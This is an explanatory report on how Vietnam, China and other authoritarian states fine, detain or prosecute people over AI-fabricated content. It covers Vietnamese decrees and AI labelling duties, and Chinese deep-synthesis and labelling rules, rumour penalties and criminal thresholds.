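# Penalties for AI-fabricated content and state control of information in Vietnam, China and other authoritarian states

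## Synthetic media and the older offence of spreading false information

In January 2026, police in Hanoi fined a man for posting an AI-generated video of himself riding a giant python in the city's Hoan Kiem Lake (Minh Nga, *Hanoi man fined for posting AI-generated video of giant python*, 2026). Vietnam, China and several other authoritarian states fine, detain or imprison people for making or sharing content fabricated with AI, usually on the ground that it damaged someone's reputation or disturbed public order. The question is whether these penalties prevent real harm, whether they also suppress legitimate speech, and how an outsider could tell. The answer also matters for international rules on AI content, since any common standard would have to apply in these states as well as in democracies.

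### Terms

Synthetic media means images, audio, video or text that AI has generated or substantially altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that imitates a real person's face, body or voice, such as a cloned recording of a minister's voice. An AI video of a flood that never happened is synthetic media but not a deepfake. The distinction matters for penalties because a deepfake always involves an identifiable person who may have a complaint. To penalise the flood video, a government has to point to some other harm, such as panic or damage to a town's reputation.

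A false-information offence is a rule that punishes spreading untrue information, whatever tool made it. Chinese law and police speak of "rumours".

An administrative penalty is a fine, a warning or a short detention that police or other officials impose without a criminal trial. A criminal penalty follows a conviction in court and can mean years in prison. A Vietnamese government decree on planning and investment formally separates the two, defining administrative violations as those that "do not constitute a criminal offence". The main difference for the person punished is that no judge reviews the evidence before officials impose an administrative penalty, so anyone who disputes it has to challenge it afterwards.

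### Vietnam's Article 101

Until July 2026, Vietnam usually fined people for false posts under Decree 15/2020, a government decree on violations in postal services, telecommunications and information technology that took effect on 15 April 2020. *New Penalties for Posting Fake News on Social Networks* (2020), by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, describes the specific fines for users who post or share fake news as one of the decree's most notable features. Those fines are in Article 101, which the legal publisher LawNet's explainer *Vietnam* sets out in English.

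Two of the eight headings in Article 101 matter most for AI content. One covers fake or false information that attacks the "prestige, honor and dignity" of organisations, authorities or individuals. The other covers fictitious information that causes panic or incites violence or crime. Officials now justify penalties for AI content on these same grounds of reputational and public-order harm, which predate the current generation of video tools. Most of the other headings have little to do with truth. They cover superstition and pornography, gory descriptions of accidents, pirated or banned works, advertisements for prohibited goods, links to prohibited material, and maps that omit part of the territory Vietnam claims.

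The fine for each of the eight is VND 10–20 million (roughly US$400–800) for organisations, and offenders must also delete the content. Individuals pay half, or VND 5–10 million, under Article 4(3) of the same decree, and Hạo Thiên gives the same figure in *Compared to the old regulations, how will the penalty level*. News reports often miss this. Minh Nga's article on the python video, for instance, gives VND 10–20 million as the range for individuals. Tilleke & Gibbins put the fine for a social network that fails to block or remove violating content at VND 50–70 million, with possible suspension of its licence. This gives platforms good reason to delete content before checking whether it breaks the law.

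The English versions of Article 101 differ on whether intent matters, which could decide a case. LawNet's translation requires the poster to share the false information "with the aims of" distorting, slandering or damaging, while Tilleke & Gibbins' summary requires only that the information offends someone's reputation. A person who passes on a false story in good faith would therefore be liable only under the second version. LawNet's commentary nevertheless leans towards the harsher reading, warning that Vietnam has fined many people for sharing false information unintentionally. It also counts unverified information as false, which is considerably broader than the article's wording.

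It is less clear how the fines relate to criminal law. Tilleke & Gibbins describe them as additional to any civil or criminal liability. But if an administrative violation is by definition less serious than a crime, a single post should lead to either a fine or prosecution, depending on its seriousness. Decree 174/2026 replaced these fines with higher ones on 1 July 2026 but kept the half rate for individuals, as the law firm VCI Legal explains in *Decree No. 174/2026/ND-CP Prescribing Penalties for Administrative Violations* (2026).

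### China's rumour penalties and the 2013 interpretation

China also punishes false information through both administrative and criminal law. Article 25 of the Public Security Administration Punishments Law of 2005 allowed police to detain a person for up to ten days, and to add a fine of up to 500 yuan, for spreading rumours or making false reports of disasters and epidemics so as to disturb public order. A revised law replaced the 2005 law in January 2026. Most people whom Chinese police punish over online rumours receive this kind of administrative penalty and are not tried in a criminal court.

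Under Article 246 of China's Criminal Law, a person who publicly humiliates someone else or invents stories about them can go to prison for up to three years if the circumstances are "serious". In September 2013 the Supreme People's Court and the Supreme People's Procuratorate, China's highest prosecuting body, issued a judicial interpretation defining "serious" for online cases. Such interpretations are general instructions on how to apply a statute, issued outside any particular case. This one came into force on 10 September, and China Justice Observer still lists it as valid in its entry *Interpretation on Several Issues concerning the Application of Laws*.

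Its best-known provision treats circumstances as serious if internet users have clicked on or viewed the defamatory information at least 5,000 times or forwarded it at least 500 times, as China Law & Practice reported in *Legislation roundup* (2013). China Daily (2015) lists the alternatives: significant harm to the victim or the victim's family, such as mental illness or suicide; an administrative punishment for libel in the previous two years; and a catch-all for "other serious circumstances". Someone whom police have punished for libel in the previous two years can therefore face prosecution for another libel even if hardly anybody reads it.

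The thresholds, such as 500 reposts, apply to defamation, although commentators sometimes describe them as if they made any rumour a crime. A prosecutor still has to show that the defendant spread invented facts about another person. Whether the defamation is serious enough for prison then depends on how many people repost it, which the defendant does not control. Creemers, in *China's new rules for online expression* (2013), explained that courts may also add together several unpunished posts that each fall below the threshold.

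Two other parts of the interpretation extend it beyond disputes between private people. Criminal defamation cases normally start with a complaint by the victim, but Creemers noted an exception for cases that gravely harm social order or national interests, including those involving mass incidents, ethnic or religious clashes, "vile" social or international influence, or harm to the national image. The interpretation also covers people who fabricate false information and spread it online, even if they defame nobody. The charge against them is "creating disturbances" under Article 293 of the Criminal Law. Human Rights Watch objected to this in its statement *China* (2013), arguing that the authorities already used the charge routinely against activists and had now extended it from physical actions to online expression.

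Officials justified the interpretation by saying that online slander was growing and courts needed a common standard. Shine, a Shanghai news outlet, quoted the prosecutors' spokesman Sun Jungong on the increase in cases and on users who had invented rumours about others and false information on sensitive social issues. Some early cases fit that account fairly well. A Beijing court convicted the blogger Qin Zhihui of slandering several public figures, including the television host Yang Lan, and found the circumstances serious under the 500-repost threshold. It also convicted him of creating disturbances, over a false post about compensation after the 2011 Wenzhou train crash. Other cases fit the account badly. *Gansu Teenager Detained Under New Rules on Online Rumors*, published by a US congressional commission, records that police in Gansu province detained a teenager under the new rules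 within weeks of the interpretation. The commission describes the thresholds as applying to content that officials "deem to be" defamatory, a qualification that matters for everything built on the rule.

### What a rule about AI adds

None of these older texts depends on AI, and police have brought charges that don't mention it. The Hanoi man was charged with providing and sharing false information on social media. Police in Lam Dong province used the same offence against a woman whose YouTube channel carried invented horror stories set in the highland city of Da Lat, as VietNamNet reported in *Woman fined for using AI to fabricate 400 YouTube videos*. After the python video, Hanoi police warned the public that using AI to spread false information, impersonate people or defame them was strictly prohibited. Vietnamese law already prohibited at least spreading false information and defamation,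 whatever tool was used.

A government that can already punish this content might still want a rule specific to AI, partly because of the volume. Investigators in Lam Dong counted 415 videos that one person had made between June and December 2025. An offence that requires officials to examine each item and find it false is hard to enforce on that scale. A labelling duty, which is a legal duty to mark content as AI-generated either visibly or in its metadata, is easier to enforce because officials need only check for the mark. It may also suit speakers. A person who wants to publish a fantasy video can add a label and know they have complied, whereas nobody can be sure of complying with a ban on information that damages prestige. The drawback is that officials can then punish a missing label without showing that the video deceived or hurt anyone.

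A sexual deepfake harms the woman whose face it uses even if every viewer knows it is fake, so an offence based on falsity does not address that harm. Defamation law may not address it either if the video makes no believable claim about her. A rule against the unauthorised use of a person's likeness addresses the harm directly.

Article 101 applies to users, and the neighbouring provisions on social networks apply to the platforms where users post. Neither covers a company that sells a face-swapping app but publishes nothing itself. A government that wants such a company to watermark the app's output or refuse certain requests needs a new rule.

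These are good reasons, and a democratic legislature could give the same ones. They are much weaker for ordinary fake news made with AI. The older offence already covers it, so a separate AI provision mostly adds a heavier penalty or a stronger warning. It makes sense to ask which of these gaps any particular AI law fills.

Legislators have attached the new rules to the old ones. Vietnam's *Decree 328/2026/ND-CP prevention and combat of fake news and false information* (2026) cites the Penal Code and the Law on Handling of Administrative Violations among its legal bases. Chinese regulators' rules on AI content likewise leave much of the punishment to existing police and criminal law. The unsettled points in the older offences therefore carry over to the new rules, and these may include whether an honest mistake counts and how much disturbance is enough.

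### What "authoritarian" means

An authoritarian state here is one whose people cannot replace the government through free and fair elections, and whose courts, parliament and press do little to restrain it. Two bodies publish more precise yearly classifications.

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg draws on the judgements of thousands of scholars and country experts. In its *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) sort countries into four types. A closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for the executive and lacks fundamentals such as freedom of expression and association. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections but falls short on those freedoms and on the fairness of the vote. The other two types are electoral and liberal democracies. The report counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025.

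Freedom House, a Washington non-profit, scores political rights and civil liberties out of 100 and rates countries Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Its ratings represent a consensus of analysts, expert advisers and staff, according to the Global Democracy Coalition's *Freedom in the World Report 2026* (2026). Freedom House scores internet freedom separately. The figures below come from its current list, *Countries and Territories*, and the regime types come from V-Dem.

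| State | V-Dem regime type, 2025 | Freedom House score and status | Internet freedom score and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Closed autocracy | 9, Not Free | 9, Not Free |
| Vietnam | Closed autocracy | 20, Not Free | 22, Not Free |
| United Arab Emirates | Closed autocracy | 18, Not Free | 28, Not Free |
| Russia | Electoral autocracy | 12, Not Free | 17, Not Free |
| Türkiye | Electoral autocracy | 32, Not Free | 31, Not Free |
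| Pakistan | Electoral autocracy | 32, Partly Free | 27, Not Free |

The sources agree on nearly all of this. The exception is Pakistan, which has the same Freedom House total as Türkiye but a better status, because Freedom House weighs political rights and civil liberties separately and Pakistan does better on civil liberties. On the internet, where AI content circulates, Freedom House rates Pakistan Not Free as well. V-Dem does not mark its classification of any of these six countries as uncertain. The sources disagree more about freer countries. V-Dem classifies India as an electoral autocracy, while Freedom House gives it 62 points and rates it Partly Free.

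The label "authoritarian" describes a state's institutions and does not prove that any one penalty is unjust. Police in a closed autocracy who punish a man for cloning a stranger's voice to steal money are doing what police anywhere should do. A state's bad score also cannot serve as independent evidence that its punishments for speech are wrong, because both classifications include freedom of expression, so the score partly reflects those punishments.

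Whether a state is authoritarian does affect how far anyone can check a particular case. Where courts are independent and reporters can work freely, a person who disputes a fine can make the police show their evidence in public. In Vietnam and China, the public version of a case usually comes from the police through state-controlled media. The Hanoi man's admission that his video was misleading and hurt the reputation of the city's landmarks reached readers this way. An admission made during police questioning is weak evidence that the content did any harm, or even that its maker thought so.

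## Vietnam's laws on AI-fabricated content

Vietnam added AI to its speech rules at several levels of law in under a year. The National Assembly, the country's parliament, passes laws that prohibit conduct in broad terms, and the government issues decrees that set a fine for each kind of violation. Decrees rank below laws, but ordinary people are more likely to encounter decrees because police use them to fine people for posts. Prison sentences come from the Penal Code, which is a law.

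### The Cybersecurity Law

Article 7 of the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Cybersecurity* (2025), also known as Law 116/2025, lists prohibited online acts. Article 7(2)(g) bans using AI or other new technologies to "illegally impersonate another person's video, images, or voice". It also bans "creating, posting, or disseminating" any of the information listed in Article 7(1).

That list covers slander and false information that causes panic or obstructs state agencies. It also covers propaganda against the State, which includes defaming "the people's authority" and insulting the flag, the anthem, leaders or national heroes, as well as distorting history and denying revolutionary achievements. An insult doesn't have to be false, so the ban could also cover an AI caricature of a leader that no viewer would take for real, under the same point of the same article as a fraudster's cloned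 voice.

The semicolon makes it somewhat unclear whether the second half applies only to people who use AI. If it does, insulting a leader with an AI video is a separate violation from insulting him in a typed post. If it doesn't, the second half mostly repeats Article 7(1), which already bans posting this material whatever tool made it. Either way, the point adds the word "creating", so a person could in principle break the law by generating a banned video and never posting it. This probably has little practical effect, since police usually learn of a video because someone has posted it.

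### The AI Law

The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (Law 134/2025) mostly regulates companies that build and sell AI systems, but the prohibitions in its Article 7 apply to everyone. Article 7(2)(b) bans using simulations of real people or events to "intentionally and systematically deceive or manipulate" others if this seriously harms their rights or interests. Article 7(2)(d) bans making or spreading fake content, but only if it could seriously endanger the country's security or public order and safety. The Hanoi python video would almost certainly fall outside both, since one clip is not systematic and a man riding a snake poses no serious danger to public order.

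These thresholds protect speakers less than they seem to. Article 7(2)(a) also bans using AI "to commit acts prohibited by law", and the Cybersecurity Law prohibits false information that obstructs a state agency, however minor the obstruction. Anyone who uses AI to make such content therefore appears to breach the AI Law too, even if they meet neither threshold. A defence lawyer could reasonably argue that the specific thresholds would be pointless if the general ban covered everything, but nothing in Article 7 gives the specific provisions priority.

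The more original part of the law is the labelling duty in Article 11, which varies by role. Providers, meaning anyone who puts an AI system on the market under their own name, must ensure that the audio, images and video their systems generate carry a machine-readable mark. This duty covers companies that sell face-swapping apps, which the older fines did not cover. Such an app would probably also count as medium-risk, a category for systems that can confuse people who don't realise the content comes from AI. Its provider would then have to notify the Ministry of Science and Technology of the classification before launch.

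A deployer is an organisation or individual that uses an AI system in "professional, commercial or service provision activities". Deployers must notify the public when AI-generated or AI-edited content, including text, is likely to confuse people about whether events or characters are real. They must also put an easily recognisable label on audio, images or video that imitate a real person or recreate an actual event. For films and other creative works, the label may take a form that doesn't interfere with the work.

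Article 3(5) excludes personal, non-commercial use from the definition of a deployer. Someone who posts an AI joke from a private account therefore has no duty under the law to label it, while a professional channel funded by advertising does. Someone who posts AI jokes from an account they also use to sell cosmetics is harder to classify. The one labeling rule that private users can break is Article 7(5), which prohibits erasing or falsifying mandatory labels, so cropping a required label out of someone else's video is a violation.

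Decree 142/2026, which implements the law, could also affect whether ordinary users must label their posts. Article 11(6) of the law authorises the government to regulate the "forms of notification and labelling". That wording covers how people label, while the law itself determines who must do so. A decree that extended the duty to private users would be hard to reconcile with Article 3(5).

The law does not apply to AI activities that exclusively serve national defence, security or cipher work. A security agency that produced synthetic media solely for those purposes would not have to label it under the law.

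### Decree 174 and the move to higher fines

Decree 174/2026 took effect on 1 July 2026. The Dong Nai provincial government described the decree's aim as a "safe and civilized cyberspace" (Dong Nai Department of Science and Technology, *New regulations on liabilities in social media usage*, 2026). Article 95 sets the fines for social media users (Gia Huy, *Violations of regulations regarding responsible use of social media services*, 2026).

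Both bands of fines apply whether or not AI made the content. VietnamPlus, the state news agency's website, lists the acts in each band. False or defamatory content that harms the reputation of an agency, organisation or individual carries a fine of VND 20–30 million. False information that causes panic, damages economic activity or disrupts state agencies carries a fine of VND 30–50 million, as does content that distorts history or undermines national unity. The lower band also applies to people who use social media to imitate news reports or interviews, and to page administrators who fail to remove unlawful content when officials order them to.

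VietnamPlus reports that the decree fines social media users up to VND 50 million (about US$1,900). This is misleading for most users, because VCI Legal notes that individuals are fined at half the rate, which limits their fines to VND 25 million.

### Decree 330

Seven weeks later, on 19 August 2026, the Government of Vietnam issued a second set of fines in *Decree 330/2026/ND-CP sanctioning administrative violations in cybersecurity and personal data protection* (2026), which took effect the same day. The Minister of Public Security, whose ministry runs the police, had proposed the decree. Three of its articles matter most for fabricated content.

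Article 9, which covers content that affects security and order, sets fines of VND 10–20 million for fake information "affecting security and order" and for untruthful or distorted content that affects the operation or reputation of agencies, organisations or the "People's administration". The same fines apply to "inappropriate" content that affects the dignity of the flag, leaders or national heroes, whether or not the content is false. The lower band of VND 5–10 million includes sharing "unverified information related to history and revolutionary traditions".

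Article 11, on content that confuses the public, sets a fine of VND 10–20 million for creating or spreading "untruthful or unverified information" that affects other people's rights and the online information environment. Because the article covers "unverified" information, a person could be liable for posting something true if nobody had confirmed it at the time. Decree 330 thus makes explicit LawNet's broader reading of the 2020 fines.

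Article 11 also sets higher fines for making content than for sharing it, at least on paper. "Providing or sharing" content that offends good customs or is likely to harm the community carries a fine of VND 5–10 million, while "creating or disseminating" it carries a fine of VND 10–20 million. Sharing and disseminating are nearly the same act, so the fine can double depending on which term an officer applies. A person who made a video with AI has plainly created it and can expect the higher fine. Police may also confiscate the means of the violation, which presumably includes a phone or computer.

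People who describe their own medical treatment are exempt from some of these fines. There is no exemption for satire, fiction or content with an AI label. A label would help someone argue that their video misled nobody, but Decree 330 doesn't make it a defence.

Article 12 extends liability to people who run pages and groups. They face fines of VND 10–20 million if they take no measures to prevent, detect or remove unlawful content, and VND 20–30 million if they fail to act on an official request. Unlike Decree 174, which made administrators liable for ignoring an order, Decree 330 can make them liable even if they never received one.

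### One post under three decrees

Suppose a man posts an AI-generated video of an invented scene in which staff at a local land office demand bribes, and the video harms the office's reputation. His fine depends heavily on when he posts it, but the amounts printed in the decrees can't be compared directly because they don't all apply to the same kind of offender. Decrees 15/2020 and 174/2026 print the amounts for organisations, and individuals pay half. For its cybersecurity offences, Decree 330 prints the amounts for individuals, and organisations pay double (Article 7(1)).

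| Fine for the land-office video (VND) | Decree 15/2020 | Decree 174/2026 | Decree 330/2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount printed in the decree | 10–20 million | 20–30 million | 10–20 million |
| Who pays the printed amount | Organisations | Organisations | Individuals |
| What an individual pays | 5–10 million | 10–15 million | 10–20 million |
| What an organisation pays | 10–20 million | 20–30 million | 20–40 million |
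| Middle of the individual's band | 7.5 million | 12.5 million | 15 million |
| In force from | 15 April 2020 | 1 July 2026 | 19 August 2026 |

Anyone comparing the printed amounts would conclude that Decree 330 had returned the fine to its 2020 level. For an individual it has doubled.

Many people fined over false posts before July 2026 paid exactly VND 7.5 million because that is the middle of the VND 5–10 million band in the table. Under Vietnam's Law on Handling of Administrative Violations, the standard fine is the middle of the band, and officials raise or lower it for aggravating or mitigating circumstances. The first reported fine under Decree 174 also fits this rule. The Vietnamese's *Việt Nam Decree 174* (2026) reported that police in Lào Cai province fined a man VND 12.5 million on 7 July over a crude comment about local police. A fine of VND 7.5 million is therefore very weak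 evidence of how harmful police thought a post was, and usually means only that they found nothing unusual about the case.

The result changes if the video also disrupts the land office's work, for example because angry residents crowd in. Decree 174 puts this in its higher band, so an individual would pay VND 15–25 million. Decree 330 keeps the fine at VND 10–20 million. Decree 330, the newer of the two, is therefore harsher on damage to an agency's reputation and more lenient on disruption of its work, which is odd if the aim is to punish the more serious harm more heavily. I doubt anyone intended this. More likely, two decrees drafted for different fields happen to overlap.

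### Which decree governs now

Decree 330 does not repeal Decree 174, so both are in force, and both cover the land-office video. Under Article 1(3) of Decree 330, that decree applies if the person committed the act "in the fields of cybersecurity and personal data protection", and another decree applies if the act breaches an obligation in that other decree's specialised field.

Under this rule, the better view is that Decree 330 has governed false posts like the land-office video since 19 August 2026. Decree 174 still applies to acts that Decree 330 doesn't list, such as imitating a news report. An official who wanted the higher fine for disruption could use the second half of the rule to argue for Decree 174, which presents its fines as penalties for misusing social network services, arguably a separate field. But almost every false post is on a social network, so this reading would leave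 Article 9 of Decree 330 covering very little.

Under the transitional rule in Article 81, officials apply to older posts the decree that was in force when the person posted, unless Decree 330 is more lenient. A man who posted the video in July 2026 would pay a fine under Decree 174 for harming the office's reputation, but he could ask for the lower Decree 330 fine if the charge were disruption. The rules may change again when Vietnam's Data Security Law takes effect in July 2027.

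### The AI clauses in Decree 330

Although the Cybersecurity Law bans AI impersonation, Decree 330 has no general fine for it. Among the content offences early in the decree, only Article 15(1)(m) mentions AI, and it covers AI products that copy or exploit original works without respecting intellectual property. Article 34(2)(c) sets a fine of VND 30–50 million for using AI or deepfakes to forge faces or voices, but only when the forgery is used to get through an account's identity check. This is a sensible rule against bank fraud, but it doesn't apply to deepfakes posted for others to watch.

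The broadest AI clause, Article 67(3)(c), is in the part of the decree on personal data. It covers using or developing AI systems "for the purpose of harming security and order", or to infringe another person's honour, dignity or property. The fine is VND 70–100 million, but the amounts printed in this part of the decree are again for organisations, so an individual would pay VND 35–50 million.

This clause could cover sexual deepfakes that a falsity offence misses, because it protects dignity and applies whether or not anyone believed the video. It could also cover a deepfake of an official, in which case police could choose between Article 9, with a standard fine of VND 15 million, and Article 67, where the middle of the band is VND 42.5 million. Article 67 is about protecting personal data in AI systems, so it should apply only where the maker processed someone's personal data, such as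 their face or voice, though the clause doesn't state that limit. Article 41 also allows fines of VND 15–25 million for individuals who process personal data to create fabricated or panic-causing information.

Decree 330 sets no fine for leaving off an AI label, so Vietnam's new labelling duty is largely separate from its fines for false posts. A deployer can breach the duty with a harmless video, and a private user who has no duty to label can still be fined for posting a false one.

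### The definition of fake news

The Vietnamese government set out a shared definition of falsity in Decree 328/2026, which it issued on the same day as Decree 330 and which took effect on 5 October 2026. Neither Decree 174 nor Decree 330 relies on such a definition. Article 3(1) of Decree 328 defines fake news and false information as information that is "untrue or only partly true" and that infringes national security, reputation or image, social order, or someone's lawful rights and interests. The types it lists include misleading, defamatory and distorted information.

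The words "only partly true" widen the definition considerably. If staff at the land office really do take bribes, and the man made his AI video to illustrate a practice he had seen, the video would be partly true because the complaint is accurate even though the scene is invented. It could still meet the definition because it damages the office's reputation. The definition does not depend on intent, so an honest mistake can also qualify.

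A fantasy video is untrue by design, so whether it counts as fake news depends on whether officials think it infringes something on the list. Article 4 then grades the harm. The most serious class includes information that could incite riots or cause profound public anxiety, and information that infringes the reputation of the Party, the State or their senior leaders. False information that directly harms a specific person or organisation within a limited scope belongs to the lower class.

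Decree 328 governs how ministries and local People's Committees decide that something is false, after which they can label it, have it removed and publish who was responsible. The decree sets no fines. The officials' label, "FAKE NEWS, FALSE INFORMATION", is a judgement about a video's truth, while the AI Law's label describes how someone made the video. Article 10(2)(c) provides for officials to put their label on fake news that an AI system generated.

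### When a post becomes a crime

Officials can prosecute under the Penal Code when they consider a post too serious for a fine. Article 117 punishes making, storing or spreading material intended to oppose the State, including fabricated material that alarms the public. The sentence is five to twelve years in prison, or up to twenty in especially serious cases. Article 331 punishes "abusing democratic freedoms" to infringe the interests of the State, organisations or individuals, with up to seven years in prison. Neither article mentions AI, but both can cover AI-fabricated content.

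Article 288 covers illegally providing or using information on computer and telecommunications networks. According to *Tăng cường phổ biến, tuyên truyền, giáo dục, hướng dẫn sử dụng*, a school handout on internet safety from a provincial education department (Sở Giáo dục và Đào tạo), the offence requires an illicit profit of at least VND 50 million, damage of at least VND 100 million, or bad public opinion that lowers someone's reputation.

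A person who posts the land-office video in Vietnam therefore can't tell in advance whether he risks a fine of about US$570 or a prison sentence. Which one he faces depends largely on how officials judge his purpose and the public's reaction. China's threshold of 500 reposts is crude, but a defendant can at least count the reposts.

### Removal deadlines and the power to fine

Article 29 of Decree 330 penalises online platforms that fail to remove content violating the Cybersecurity Law within 24 hours of receiving a request from the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity force. The limit is six hours in urgent cases that threaten national security. The article makes no exception for platforms that want to dispute a request first.

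The fine is VND 50–70 million, which doubles for a company to VND 100–140 million, or roughly US$3,800–5,300. That is a trivial amount for a global platform, but the remedial measures are a much stronger threat, because officials can also force the service to stop operating in Vietnam or have its app removed from app stores there. Platforms also risk a fine if, without a plausible reason, they take more than 24 hours to hand over user information that the ministry has requested in writing for an investigation. A post can therefore be removed and its author identified within about a day.

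Commune police, who work at the lowest level of government, hold much of the power to fine individuals. The Vietnamese's *Commune Police Granted Power to Fine Up to 100 Million Đồng* (2026), from an outlet critical of the government, uses a figure that is correct only for organisations. Article 72 sets a ceiling of VND 100 million for commune police chiefs in cybersecurity cases, but Article 7(2) halves it to VND 50 million for individuals. The lower ceiling still covers every fine that an individual can face under Articles 9, 11 and 12, so a chief never has to refer such a case to a higher authority because of the amount.

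Article 8 also makes whoever imposes the fine responsible for assessing whether the electronic evidence is reliable. With AI content this can be technically difficult, and a commune police chief may have no specialist to help. There is also a conflict of interest when the reputation at stake is that of the local authorities. In the Lào Cai case, commune police imposed the fine for a comment aimed at police.

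### How many people Vietnam has fined

Officials do not appear to have published a national total for AI cases. A total would be hard to compile, because fines under Articles 9 and 11 are for false or unverified information, and the charge need not record how the person made it. The reported cases are those that police and the press chose to publicise, so they can't show how often police punish AI content or whether the rate is rising. Better figures could exist in future, because Decree 328 requires ministries and People's Committees to send the results of their fake-news decisions to the Ministry of Public Security, although it does not require the ministry to publish them.

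## China's laws on AI-fabricated content

China has no general AI law like Vietnam's. Its regulators have written narrower rules on what companies that run AI apps and online platforms must label, check and report. People who post false content are subject to older police and criminal laws. The company rules help the police because they require AI apps to identify their users and keep records.

### What AI companies must do

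The Deep Synthesis Provisions took effect on 10 January 2023. Regulators use "deep synthesis" to mean techniques that create or edit text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes, so the term covers nearly all synthetic media. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has an English text titled *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022).

A company that offers such a service must verify each user's identity, for example through a phone number or identity card, and may not let unverified users publish. It must review what users type in and what the system produces. If it finds illegal or "negative" information, it must keep a record, report it to the authorities and act against the user, which can mean closing the account. If someone uses the service to make false information, the company must also help refute it.

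Apps that edit faces or voices must prompt users to notify the person concerned and obtain their consent. This gives some protection to people whose likeness appears in a deepfake, but the provisions don't require the app to check that the user has consent.

Article 6 bans users and companies from making or spreading "fake news information" with deep synthesis tools. Anyone who reprints AI-produced news must take it from a recognised source outlet, so reprinting an accurate AI bulletin from an unrecognised one would apparently still break the rule. The article also bans using deep synthesis for activities that are already illegal, and its examples include harming the nation's image.

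The provisions set no fines of their own. Article 22 applies existing laws to violations and calls for heavier penalties if the consequences are serious. It also refers cases to the police if the conduct breaches public security or criminal law.

### Visible and hidden labels

Four government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and the Ministry of Public Security, issued detailed rules for labelling AI-generated content on 14 March 2025, along with a mandatory national standard on labelling methods, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). The rules took effect on 1 September 2025, and their English text is in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). The law blog Inside Privacy describes them as implementing labelling requirements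 in earlier regulations, including the Deep Synthesis Provisions.

Article 4 requires AI services to add visible labels, meaning notices that people can clearly perceive. The label must appear on images, at the start of a video or beside its player, and at a suitable point in text or audio. Downloaded files must carry it too. The duty applies to the services listed in Article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, such as chatbots, voice cloning and face swapping, where the output might confuse or mislead the public. The list also covers any other service that generates or significantly alters content, so few AI tools fall outside it.

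A hidden label is information in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored in the file header. It must record that the content is synthetic, the name or code of the service that made it, and a reference number for the item. Regulators encourage companies to add digital watermarks but don't require them. This is a weakness because taking a screenshot or filming the screen creates a new file without the original metadata, while a watermark in the image itself is more likely to survive.

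Article 9 also allows a service to supply a file without the visible label if a user asks for one. The service's user agreement must make clear that the user is then responsible for labelling, and the service must keep logs for at least six months. This exception is presumably for people such as film editors, who can't use footage with a notice across it. It covers only the visible label, so the metadata should remain.

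Anyone who publishes synthetic content on a platform has to declare it and use the platform's labelling function (Article 10). Unlike Vietnam's AI Law, the measures make no exception for private accounts and apply whether or not the content is likely to mislead. Article 10 also forbids maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding labels, and supplying tools to do so.

### What platforms must do with unlabelled content

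Social networks and video sites often receive files made with someone else's software. Article 6 of the labelling measures requires them to check each file's metadata and choose a notice based on what they find.

| What the platform finds | Notice it must show viewers |
|---|---|
| A hidden label in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the uploader declares the content as AI-generated | The content might be AI-generated |
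| No hidden label and no declaration, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

In all three situations, the platform also adds its name or code and a reference number to the metadata, so a file that has passed through several services can carry a record of them.

If a post lacks its label, the measures require platforms to add a notice. The post can stay up unless it breaks another rule. On paper, this is a fairly mild way to deal with synthetic media.

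The "suspected" notice is riskier because detection software makes mistakes and Article 6 sets no accuracy standard for it. If a witness films a real factory fire and the platform wrongly marks the video as suspected AI, viewers may dismiss genuine evidence, and the platform's metadata entry stays with the file. The measures give the witness no procedure for correcting the label, although Article 10 forbids harming people's lawful rights through improper labelling. The Deep Synthesis Provisions require companies to provide an appeals channel only if they offer deep synthesis services.

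App stores must ask developers whether an app offers generative AI and, if it does, check its labelling documents before listing it.

### Police penalties for rumours

On 1 January 2026, the rumour clause of the Public Security Administration Punishments Law moved from Article 25 to Article 29, and its maximum fine doubled from 500 to 1,000 yuan, or about US$150 (National People's Congress, *Penalties for Violations of Public Security Administration*, 2025, English text). Article 25 now bars police from punishing violations that they fail to discover within six months.

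Article 29 punishes "deliberately spreading rumors", falsely reporting dangers, epidemics, disasters or police emergencies, and otherwise intentionally disturbing public order. The usual penalty is five to ten days' detention, to which police may add a fine. In minor cases, they impose either detention of up to five days or a fine. The fine is small compared with Vietnam's standard fine of about US$570 for an individual who commits the equivalent offence under Decree 330. But that decree does not let police detain offenders.

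The revised law adds "deliberately" before "spreading rumors". The 2005 text required intent only for disturbing public order, so the revision should protect people who pass on false information they believe. But in an early case, reported by Jiang (2026) in *Police warn of criminal punishment for spreading fake AI-generated content*, police in Sichuan punished a woman for rumour-mongering over a crime story that a chatbot had invented when she asked for a true one, even though they accepted that she had believed it.

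The law doesn't define "rumour". Several other articles can also apply to AI content. Article 50 covers insults and defamation. Article 62 covers deceiving people by posing as an official or using someone else's identity, as many deepfake scams do. Article 35 protects the reputation of "heroes and martyrs". Violations carry a fine of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan or five to ten days' detention, with up to fifteen days in more serious cases.

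### Criminal penalties

Under Article 3 of the same law, police punish an act themselves only if it is not serious enough for a criminal penalty. For false information, that depends on how much disorder the content caused, with no numerical threshold like the 500 reposts used for defamation.

The main criminal provision is Article 291-1(2) of the Criminal Law, added in 2015. It applies to people who invent false information about a danger, epidemic, disaster or police emergency and spread it online or through other media, and to people who spread such information knowing it to be false. Their conduct is an offence only if it seriously disturbs social order. The sentence is up to three years in prison, or three to seven if the consequences are serious.

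The legislature limited this offence to four subjects. It covers a fabricated video of a dam bursting but not one of a mayor taking cash, even if many people believe it. Prosecutors can still use the "creating disturbances" charge in Article 293, also translated as "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", which is not limited to particular subjects. The 2013 interpretation extended that charge to online falsehoods.

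| Provision | Conduct | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Public security law, Article 29 | Spreading rumours or false emergency reports | 5–10 days' detention, plus an optional fine of up to 1,000 yuan; in minor cases, up to 5 days or a fine of up to 1,000 yuan |
| Public security law, Article 30 | Picking quarrels, administrative form | 5–10 days or a fine of up to 1,000 yuan; in more serious cases, 10–15 days, plus an optional fine of up to 2,000 yuan |
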